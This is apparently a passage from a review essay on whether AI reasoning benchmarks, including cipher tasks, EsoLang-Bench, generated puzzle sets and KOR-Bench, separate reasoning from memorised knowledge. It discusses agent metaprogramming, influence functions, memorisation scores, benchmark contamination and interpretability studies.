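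A model is unlikely to have memorised the solution to a cipher that nobody had solved, so in that respect these cases are stronger than most benchmarks. But they do not separate reasoning from knowledge, because the model relied on languages, place names, military history and known methods of codebreaking. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen lists features that make historical problems suitable for current models, including the use of many languages and of custom-written code. He considers it most important that a solution can be clearly proved or disproved. Ciphers meet that condition well, since a wrong key almost always produces gibberish.

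An experiment that gave the model less information had a very different result. *Rashid* (2026) disguised texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French with a cipher that replaces each letter with another, and asked GPT-5.1 to decipher them and translate them into English. The model had some word meanings and translated examples, but it didn't know the language or the substitutions. It consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. Its translations scored 36 on a measure of overlap with the correct ones, when undoing the cipher should have brought the score close to 61. One possible cause of the contrast with the Enigma case is that GPT-5.1 was looking for likely text in the wrong language. Other possible causes are that GPT-6 Astra, the model in the Enigma case, is newer and could run its own programs.

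## Rare programming languages and the use of tools

GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software to break the Enigma message, so that result doesn't show what the model could have done without tools. Rare programming languages allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can set the same problem in a common language and a rare one, with or without tools, and check every answer automatically.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems in each of five esoteric languages, invented as experiments or jokes rather than for practical work.

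### Five odd languages

| Language | How a program works | Tagged GitHub projects |
|---|---|---:|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a tape | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and execution can move in four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | Functions act on other functions, and there are no variables | 25 |
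| Shakespeare | The program is a play whose dialogue does the calculation | 11 |

Sharma and Chopra counted the projects that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had tagged with each language's name. Python had about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. But the five rare languages all date from 2003 or earlier, so a model may have learned some of their rules during training.

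Brainfuck's tape is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255 and starting at 0. This short program uses two of them:

```
+++      three in the first cell
>++      two in the second cell
[<+>-]   repeat until the second cell is zero
```

The computer ignores the words. A plus sign adds 1 to the current cell, and > moves one cell to the right. The commands in square brackets repeat while the current cell is not zero. Each pass moves left, adds 1, moves right and subtracts 1.

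| Moment | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the loop | 3 | 2 |
| After one pass | 4 | 1 |
| After two passes | 5 | 0 |

The program has now added 3 and 2, but it still has to print the answer. Brainfuck's print command treats the 5 as a character code, and code 5 is an invisible control character. The digit "5" has code 53, so the program must add 48 before printing.

One of the easiest problems in the benchmark is to add two integers, and its tests include −3 + 10 and 999 + 1. Python can do this in one line. A Brainfuck program has to read each digit and minus sign separately and store any number above 255 across several cells.

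### Scores without tools

The problems come in four tiers of 20, from printing a fixed message to classic algorithms. A solution must pass six hidden tests. Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, which could not run code or search the web. Every prompt included a guide to the language.

The study compared five prompting strategies. One gave the model only the guide and the problem, and another added three solved examples. In the other three, a program ran the model's code and reported the results, and the model could revise its answer up to five times. Two of these also used extra model calls to criticise or plan the code, but the extra calls brought no clear benefit.

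GPT-5.4 achieved the highest score in the five rare languages, solving nine of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with feedback. The best scores in the other four were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. No model solved a problem above the easiest tier in any of the five. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Qwen and Kimi solved 79.

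Adding the three examples raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and Chopra conclude that examples cannot make up for missing training data. GPT-5.4 improved more in Befunge-98, where it went from two solved problems to seven. Some of that gain may come from copying, because the three examples were solutions to problems in the benchmark.

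It is also unclear which models earned the *EsoLang-Bench* scores. The figures above come from the May 2026 revision. In the original March version, Sharma and Chopra listed GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking where the revision lists three newer models. Yet both versions give identical scores for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, with and without examples, so the results may belong to the older models.

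### Failures in rare and very rare languages

A program can fail by breaking the language's grammar, crashing while running, or running normally but giving the wrong output. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% of GPT-5.4's attempts broke the grammar, and 35% to 60% ran but gave the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% failed before they could run. Sharma and Chopra infer that models have learned the grammar of the rare languages but not of the very rare ones.

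The paper's own counts do not fit this explanation well, because Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98. The benchmark's project page, also called *EsoLang-Bench*, gives a different breakdown of the errors, with 93.4% of the Befunge-98 errors and 59.2% of the Shakespeare errors coming from programs that failed while running. In both the page and the paper, most failed Brainfuck programs ran but gave the wrong output, and most Unlambda programs had syntax errors.

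Rarity may not explain even that contrast. Any text with properly paired brackets is a valid Brainfuck program, so a model that knew very little about the language would still make few syntax errors.

The score of zero in Whitespace probably has more than one cause. Models added explanations and other visible text to their programs, and the benchmark's software rejected those programs. The paper describes Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters, so the software may have been stricter than the language requires. Sharma and Chopra later checked and ruled out tokenisation, which they had suspected in March was partly responsible because many models alter spaces and tabs when they process text. But a model that copied the three solved examples would have scored 3.8%, so the zero suggests that models had trouble producing the text as well as understanding the rules.

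### What the comparison with Python holds constant

Each problem and its tests are the same in every language, so the algorithm is too. The Python scores show that the models knew how to solve nearly all the problems. Sharma and Chopra therefore attribute the gap mainly to scarce training data.

Switching from Python to Brainfuck changes the length of the program, the handling of memory and the precision required, as well as the language's familiarity. In Python, a programmer can store a number under a name and add it to another with one symbol. In Brainfuck, the programmer has to keep track of what each cell holds and the program's current position on the tape, and an error of one cell can make every later step wrong.

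One working Brainfuck program for adding two integers, which another program generated, is 24,500 characters long. A model that wrote each character correctly 99.99% of the time would complete a program of that length without error only about 9% of the time, compared with 99.5% for a 50-character line of Python. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they are not, and a careful programmer could write a shorter Brainfuck solution, but length alone could clearly produce a large gap. The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have cut some answers short, as a tighter limit did in the ZENT experiment.

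Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone cannot explain such low scores, because leading AI systems solve olympiad mathematics problems and program well in less common practical languages such as Rust. Neither comparison rules out difficulty alone as the explanation, because Rust has variables, functions and ordinary addition, and a mathematical proof does not require thousands of exact symbols in a row.

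One of the two researchers solved most of the problems using only the guides and the software that runs the programs. This shows that a person can solve them, but the researchers did not measure how often other people would succeed. They acknowledge that proving their explanation would require an invented language as complex as a familiar one, and control over how much of it the model saw in training. ThonPy, the version of Python that numbers lists from 1, comes closer to isolating familiarity because its programs are about as long as ordinary Python ones.

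### Agents that generate the code

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files and run programs. In March, two such agents scored 13.8% and 12.5% in Brainfuck, about twice the best score without tools. By June, newer agents were solving most of the benchmark.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on the same problems. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in order and could keep its files from one problem to the next. It could test its code any number of times but had only three chances to submit a solution. The table gives the number of problems solved, which varied by at most two when the researchers repeated the test.

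| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The same agents score within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python projects, but their averages here range from 11.3% to 99.7%.

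The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the rare language instead of writing it directly, a method Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The instructions did not suggest this. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then built Python tools that named cells, tracked the position on the tape and produced the Brainfuck commands. With these tools it generated a 24,500-character program that passed every test, and it reused them on later problems.

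The researchers banned this method to see how much it mattered. In Brainfuck, Opus then solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. These drops probably overstate the method's importance, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing access to the command line, which the agents could also have used for other kinds of testing. The generators did not need to be in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it had to write them in JavaScript and 79 in Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

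Weaker agents gained little from a written description of the method. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, and GPT-5.4 mini improved from five to eight. When the researchers also supplied working Python tools, but no solved problems, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, while Haiku still solved seven. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the method but had trouble building the tools it requires.

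These appear to be the newest published results for the benchmark. Sharma and Chopra scheduled a November 2026 update with at least 40 private problems, but no scores from it seem to have appeared. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems in the June study, so the existing set leaves almost no room to measure improvement by newer agents.

### Avoiding the rules or adapting to them

One could object that an agent working in Python has avoided the unfamiliar language, since most of its reasoning concerns variables and functions and the generator applies the odd rules. Sonnet's results with the supplied tools support this objection. Those tools already contained code for arithmetic and for printing numbers in Brainfuck, so Sonnet needed to know much less about the language to reach 64. Webb and colleagues' experiment with letter strings raised a similar doubt, because the code could do part of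 the reasoning.

The objection is weaker when the agent builds the generator itself. To write a function that copies a number from one Brainfuck cell to another, it has to understand the tape, the loop and the limit of 255. In a recorded session with slightly different rules, Opus's first generator passed only two of six tests on the addition problem. Opus worked out that its numbers were overflowing the cells and that it had not handled negative ones, then rewrote the generator, so it was learning from feedback about how an unfamiliar system behaves. Human programmers also turn hard problems into familiar ones, for example by using a compiler instead of writing machine code by hand.

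Building a generator is therefore a real form of adaptation, but it is a different ability from applying an unfamiliar rule thousands of times without error. The agent needs to get each rule right only once, and the generator then repeats it exactly. The method may not be entirely new to the models, because people have long published programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck. The researchers do not claim that the agents had never seen such material.

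A test of step-by-step rule following should forbid generators, but a test of whether an agent can get work done in an unfamiliar system should allow them. Even when generators were banned, Opus and GPT-5.4 solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems, so they could follow the language's rules directly to some extent.

### How the conditions change the score

The table combines the two studies' results for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck.

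| Conditions | Solved, out of 80 |
|---|---:|
| Language guide only | 2 |
| Guide and three solved examples | 2 |
| Guide and up to five revisions with test results | 5 |
| Agent that must write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Agent that may generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The first three scores may belong to GPT-5.2. The two studies also differ in more than their tools. For example, the agents could learn from earlier problems, and the language guides may not have matched. A sample Shakespeare solution in *EsoLang-Bench* includes the line "You are 72", which the June guide lists as invalid.

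Extra resources also help some models more than others. When Sharma and colleagues allowed more test runs per problem, Opus solved more problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Haiku stayed near the bottom. More output did not guarantee a better result either, as Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used.

Published scores for GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck include both 2.5% and 98.8%. A score on unfamiliar rules therefore means little unless the researchers state which tools the model had, what feedback it received and how much it could write.

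## What models carry over from training

Holding the tools, feedback and output length constant makes scores on unfamiliar rules easier to compare, but it doesn't settle what the scores measure. A model can't recall stored answers for an invented rule, but it can still use procedures it learned in training, and these may account for most of its success.

### Learned procedures in models and people

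Practice at substituting numbers into formulas may be enough for a model to work out that 2○1 is 15, and an invented cipher may only combine steps the model learned in training. If so, a high score mainly shows how broad the model's training was.

The usual reply is that people learn to reason too. A pupil who works out that 2○1 is 15 learned substitution from exercises, but no teacher would say the pupil merely recalled the answer. If using a learned procedure disqualified a solver, nobody could pass a reasoning test.

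This is a good reply to the claim that anything learned in training is mere recall, but how much a model relies on recall may still depend on how much it has practised. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three problems of one type may have to reason its way through the fourth. After 10,000, it may solve the next one with something like "muscle memory". The paper classes this as task contamination, in which a model has trained on examples of the same task but not on the test questions. Few people practise any puzzle 10,000 times, but a developer can easily train a model on that many examples. It therefore matters how closely a model's training must resemble the test for the model to succeed.

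### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents that made a model more likely to give a particular answer. The direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. The team instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a document x slightly more weight in training:

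influence(x) ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f measures how it responds to small changes in the model's parameters. The term ∇L(x) describes how training on the document pushes those parameters, and H is the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far each push moves them. A score of 1 means the document raises the log-probability by 1, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7.

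Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were school mathematics problems involving two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or simple equations. For every question, the team ranked the same 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data.

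The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, although the numbers differed. Many of these documents explained the method. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. One contained a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1.

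One would expect this pattern if the models had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. The slope documents are the strongest evidence. The absence of answers is weaker evidence, because a result such as 7 − 4 = 3 occurs in so many documents that each copy might have little influence even if the model has memorised it. The ranked documents were also only a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents missing from the sample, but consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

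The researchers did not test invented rules or examine the data from later training stages, and they accept that models may still retrieve answers in other cases. But for the simple mathematics they studied, the results partly support both the critics and their opponents, because the models seem to have generalised a method that their training data explained.

### Memorising and generalising at once

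Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, controlled what the models practised by training them on knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which.

Suppose Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." If Ava were lying, Ben would be a knight, and his statement would make Ava a knight too, which is a contradiction. So Ava is a knight and Ben is a knave. Now suppose Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave." A knave could not say this, because it would be true, so Ben is a knight and Ava is a knave. The method is the same but the answer is reversed, so a model that had memorised the first answer would get the second puzzle wrong.

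Xie and colleagues altered puzzles in this way and defined a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. If a model solves 95 of 100 puzzles and still solves 57 of those 95 when they change, its consistency is 57 / 95, or 0.60. Its score is the share of all puzzles that it solves only in their original form, which is (95 − 57) / 100, or 0.38.

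A model that had memorised nothing could also get a positive score by reasoning unreliably. If it had an independent 60% chance of solving each puzzle, its score would be 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The researchers therefore compared scores on training puzzles and unseen ones. Scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 on those with eight people, so unreliable reasoning cannot explain the whole effect.

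The two models in the training experiments, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, also got better at unseen puzzles. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from nearly zero. About 10²⁴ such puzzles exist, so the training set covered a negligible fraction of them.

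Memorisation and generalisation rose together partly because of how the memorisation score is calculated. Suppose a model early in training solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 60% of those after they are altered. Its memorisation score is the product of the two, 0.24. Later it solves 95% and fails only 40% of those after alteration, which gives 0.38. The score has risen because the model solves many more training puzzles, even though it is now more likely to solve the altered version of any puzzle it has solved. Llama 3 followed this pattern.

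Training with wrong answers gives further evidence that the models learned more than a list of solutions. Llama 3 improved on unseen puzzles even when every answer in its training set was wrong. Many of these answers still had some people's roles right, so the model could learn from those parts, but memorising the answers could not have helped. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the answers to its five-person training puzzles were wrong, but it did improve when no more than half were wrong.

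Extensive practice had taught the models a method for new puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when a puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The models had probably kept the usual meaning of the words, since a solver that ignored this instruction would get every role backwards.

### Practice on generated puzzles

A program can generate unlimited knights-and-knaves puzzles, and developers now train models on hundreds of puzzle types produced this way. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 generated training environments. One makes a model sort a list by reasoning, although an ordinary sorting program would be faster and more reliable. The researchers want to teach the model the process of sorting, which they hope will help it on other tasks.

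Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) introduced more than 100 puzzle generators in *REASONING GYM* and stated that endless distinct puzzles eliminate concerns about memorisation. This claim is reasonable if the concern is that models memorise whole answers, but a model can still learn the procedure that a generator's puzzles share.

To see how far such training carries over, they trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on one category of puzzle and tested them on others. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent.

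| Training category | Test category | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8 | 28.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The gains in algebra and geometry are large, and they cannot come from memorised solutions because the training did not include those categories. Some of the improvement may come from general habits, such as working in steps and giving the answer in the required form. The model did slightly worse on the ARC puzzles, which require discovering rules.

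Gains on tasks held out from within a category ranged from 2.0 percentage points for cognition puzzles to 11.7 for algebra. Each test used 50 problems and three training runs, so a 2-point gain amounts to one extra problem solved per run.

The same study tested whether training on generated mathematics problems improved scores on established benchmarks. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Larger Qwen2.5 models could complete questions from memory on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, so some of Qwen's larger gain might come from better use of remembered material. The study cannot separate this effect from better reasoning.

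*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides a harder test of transfer. The researchers further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone, without mathematics problems, then gave it 32 attempts at each problem in OlymMATH-Hard, a set of olympiad-level questions. The share it solved at least once rose from 16.0% to 36.0%. This measure can magnify small changes. If all the problems were equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would only have to rise from about 0.5% to 1.4% to produce this gain. The model had presumably met plenty of mathematics in pretraining, so the puzzles may have improved its use of methods it already knew.

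Such training also raises scores on KOR-Bench. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models on logic tasks from a set of 35 types, including Sudoku and ciphers. For the smaller model, they left out eight types that it could not learn. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on KOR-Bench, compared with 38.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.2%, compared with 54.7% for its counterpart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks overlap with the benchmark's, though they checked that no test question appeared in their training data.

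The smaller model did not beat the instruction-trained version on every benchmark. On BBEH, another set of hard reasoning tasks, the training raised its score from 3.8% to 8.0%, still below the instruction-trained version's 12.4%. Some of the smaller model's lead on KOR-Bench may come from practice on related tasks. A breakdown by category would help show how much, because the ciphers and puzzles resemble the training tasks much more than the fictional stories do.

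Even checks for repeated questions can fail when a generator draws on a small pool of material. Enigmata, a 2025 collection by Chen and colleagues, has 36 families of generated puzzles. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 84.8% of the clue-and-answer pairs in its crossword evaluation appeared word for word in the training set. A program assembled the crosswords from a pool of clues, so a new grid could consist largely of repeated clues. The researchers removed the whole crossword family for this reason.

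*SAT-RL* (2026) reports that Enigmata's test set of 1,901 puzzles includes 120 cryptographic ones and 60 about knights and knaves. A model trained on Enigmata has therefore practised the kinds of task that researchers use to separate reasoning from recall. Hiding the test puzzles keeps the model from learning their answers, but the type of task is still familiar, as with ARC's format.

Benchmark designers can hold out whole families of rules instead of individual puzzles, and report scores on practised and unpractised families separately. This requires developers to disclose what their models trained on. Without that information, a rising score on a generated benchmark could reflect either broader ability or more practice with its format.

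### What correlations between benchmarks can show

If tests of invented rules measure something other than knowledge, one might expect models to rank differently on them than on tests of knowledge. Ma and colleagues compared the KOR-Bench scores of 21 models with their scores on six other benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming and general academic subjects. KOR-Bench scores tracked MMLU-Pro scores most closely. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects, and includes many questions that require calculation.

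Ma and colleagues take this correlation as support for their design, since MMLU-Pro emphasises reasoning more than MMLU does. But they also list MMLU-Pro among the knowledge-dependent benchmarks on which reasoning is hard to distinguish from recall. Both descriptions are partly right, because MMLU-Pro also includes questions on subjects such as law, history and health. A sceptic could therefore take the same correlation as a sign that KOR-Bench measures knowledge.

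The correlation cannot settle the matter, because two separate abilities can correlate strongly if something else improves both. Suppose that a model's scores have the following parts:

knowledge score = g + k

reasoning score = g + r

Here g is whatever improves both scores, such as model size and training quality. The terms k and r are independent of g and of each other. If g has a variance of 9 across the models and k and r each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models with the same g, the correlation is zero. Ma and colleagues included models of very different sizes from the same few families, so one would expect a large shared component.

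Factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores, has the same limitation. Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 that a strong general factor accounted for much of the variation among hundreds of language models, along with a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Epoch AI, a research group, also found one dominant dimension in benchmark results, but Burnell and colleagues reported three factors in 2023 and identified one of them as reasoning. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it doesn't show that a single ability inside each model produces all its scores.

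To show that reasoning and memorised knowledge are separate abilities, researchers would need evidence that they change independently. One form of training would raise scores on invented rules without changing knowledge scores, and another would do the reverse. Psychologists have this kind of evidence about people, whose vocabulary tends to hold up with age while their performance on unfamiliar problems declines.

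On KOR-Bench, Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 69.2% on operations and 82.4% on stories, while Command R+, with 104 billion, scored 30.0% and 90.4%. A single factor cannot explain why each model beat the other in one category. Both categories state their rules, so this difference does not separate reasoning from knowledge. The larger model may have been weak at mathematics or at giving answers in the required format.

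Controlled training could provide a better test. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on language, code or mathematics. The sequences contain no facts about the world, yet they made the later training more effective. An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that particular kinds of sequence improved particular algorithmic skills. These results show that a model can learn useful procedures without facts. To establish that reasoning is separate from knowledge, researchers would also need to show that such training improves performance on invented rules much more than on knowledge tests, and that adding facts mainly improves performance on knowledge tests.

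### Abstract rules inside a model

Researchers can also study what a model has learned by examining its internal activity as it solves a problem. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using Llama 3 70B and problems that required finding an abstract rule. They describe three steps. Early parts of the model turn words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to each other. Middle parts then predict the next variable, and later parts retrieve the word that variable stands for.

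In the sequence "cup, tree, cup", for example, the model can represent the words as A, B, A. If the next two words are "lamp" and "road", the rule ABA requires "lamp" to come next. A stored list of word combinations would be of little use, because the same rule has to work with any words.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) investigated how such a mechanism develops. Webb had also worked on the 2025 study and had earlier defended GPT-3's ability to solve letter-string analogies. Li and Webb trained small models from scratch on sequences that followed either an ABA or an ABB pattern, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

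To test whether a model used an abstract rule, the researchers measured the average difference between its internal activity for ABA and ABB examples. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it processed an ABA example. If the model switched to the ABB answer even though the words had not changed, it was relying on a representation of the rule. The flip rate is the share of trials in which this happened. The table compares less varied and more varied training data.

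| Property of the training data | Less varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Distinct examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that always play the same role | All | near 0% | None | 98% |

The last row is the most relevant to invented-rule tests. When every word always appeared as A or always as B, a model could answer correctly by learning which words went with which role. All the models scored close to 100% on new sequences of the kind they had trained on, whatever their flip rate. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if all the words had had fixed roles in training, while models with much larger vocabularies still succeeded.

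A model's success can therefore depend on both abstract rules and training data. In this experiment, models trained on varied data learned the abstract mechanism, while narrow training produced a shortcut that worked equally well on the ordinary test. Models with small vocabularies eventually developed the mechanism, but only after training far beyond the point where they first answered correctly. Li and Webb also found high flip rates in a simpler kind of network that lacks attention, which language models use to relate words to one another. They conclude that data variety matters more than network design.

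The rules were extremely simple, and the small models developed only the first of the three steps found in Llama. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on a task closer to ordinary language. The model was given descriptions paired with words, then had to name the concept that a new description referred to, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite".

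Researchers found a set of directions in the model's internal activity that represented the relations between concepts and stayed similar when the examples in the prompt changed. When they corrupted the new description, restoring only this part of the activity recovered up to 98% of the lost log-probability of the correct word. Removing this part lowered the log-probability by more than 1 at some layers, which cuts the probability itself by at least 63%. The model could still partly perform the task without it, so it had other ways of finding the word.

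This shows that the model used an organised internal representation. But the task also depends on knowing what a moon is, so it cannot show reasoning without knowledge. None of these studies has established that a model uses similar mechanisms for a long cipher or an unfamiliar programming language.

### Judging the steps as well as the answer

Researchers can rarely inspect a commercial model's internal activity, because most developers do not release the parameters. Nwadike and colleagues therefore propose judging the model's written reasoning steps, or chain of thought. They argue that researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which process produced an answer, and recommend also checking whether the chain of thought is valid and faithful. It is valid if each step is correct and the steps fit together, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on.

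To test faithfulness, a researcher can change a written step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. To calculate 2○1, for example, a model might write 2 + 3 = 5 and then multiply by 3. If the researcher replaces the 5 with a 6, a model that relies on the written step should answer 18. If it still answers 15, it may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. In the rot-13 experiments, GPT-4 often reached the right answer after wrong steps, which shows how hard such results can be to interpret.

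Critics object that a chain of thought may be a plausible explanation made up to fit an answer. Nwadike and colleagues agree that this happens, but argue that researchers should measure and improve the faithfulness of written steps instead of assuming it or giving up on the steps. This is sensible, though commercial models also often hide their full reasoning.

Their definition of reasoning is narrower than the one behind most invented-rule tests. They describe reasoning as a search in which each result affects what to do next and when to stop. Solving a word ladder fits because the solver tries a word, sees where it leads and may have to go back. Calculating 2○1 does not, since the same few operations work for every pair of numbers. By this standard, many of KOR-Bench's operation questions test the ability to follow a procedure rather than reasoning.

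Checking a model's steps can show that it worked an answer out, but not how much it had practised on similar problems. A model that has solved 10,000 of them could write the same valid and faithful solution as a model solving its first. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what each model trained on, or control the training themselves, as Li and Webb did.
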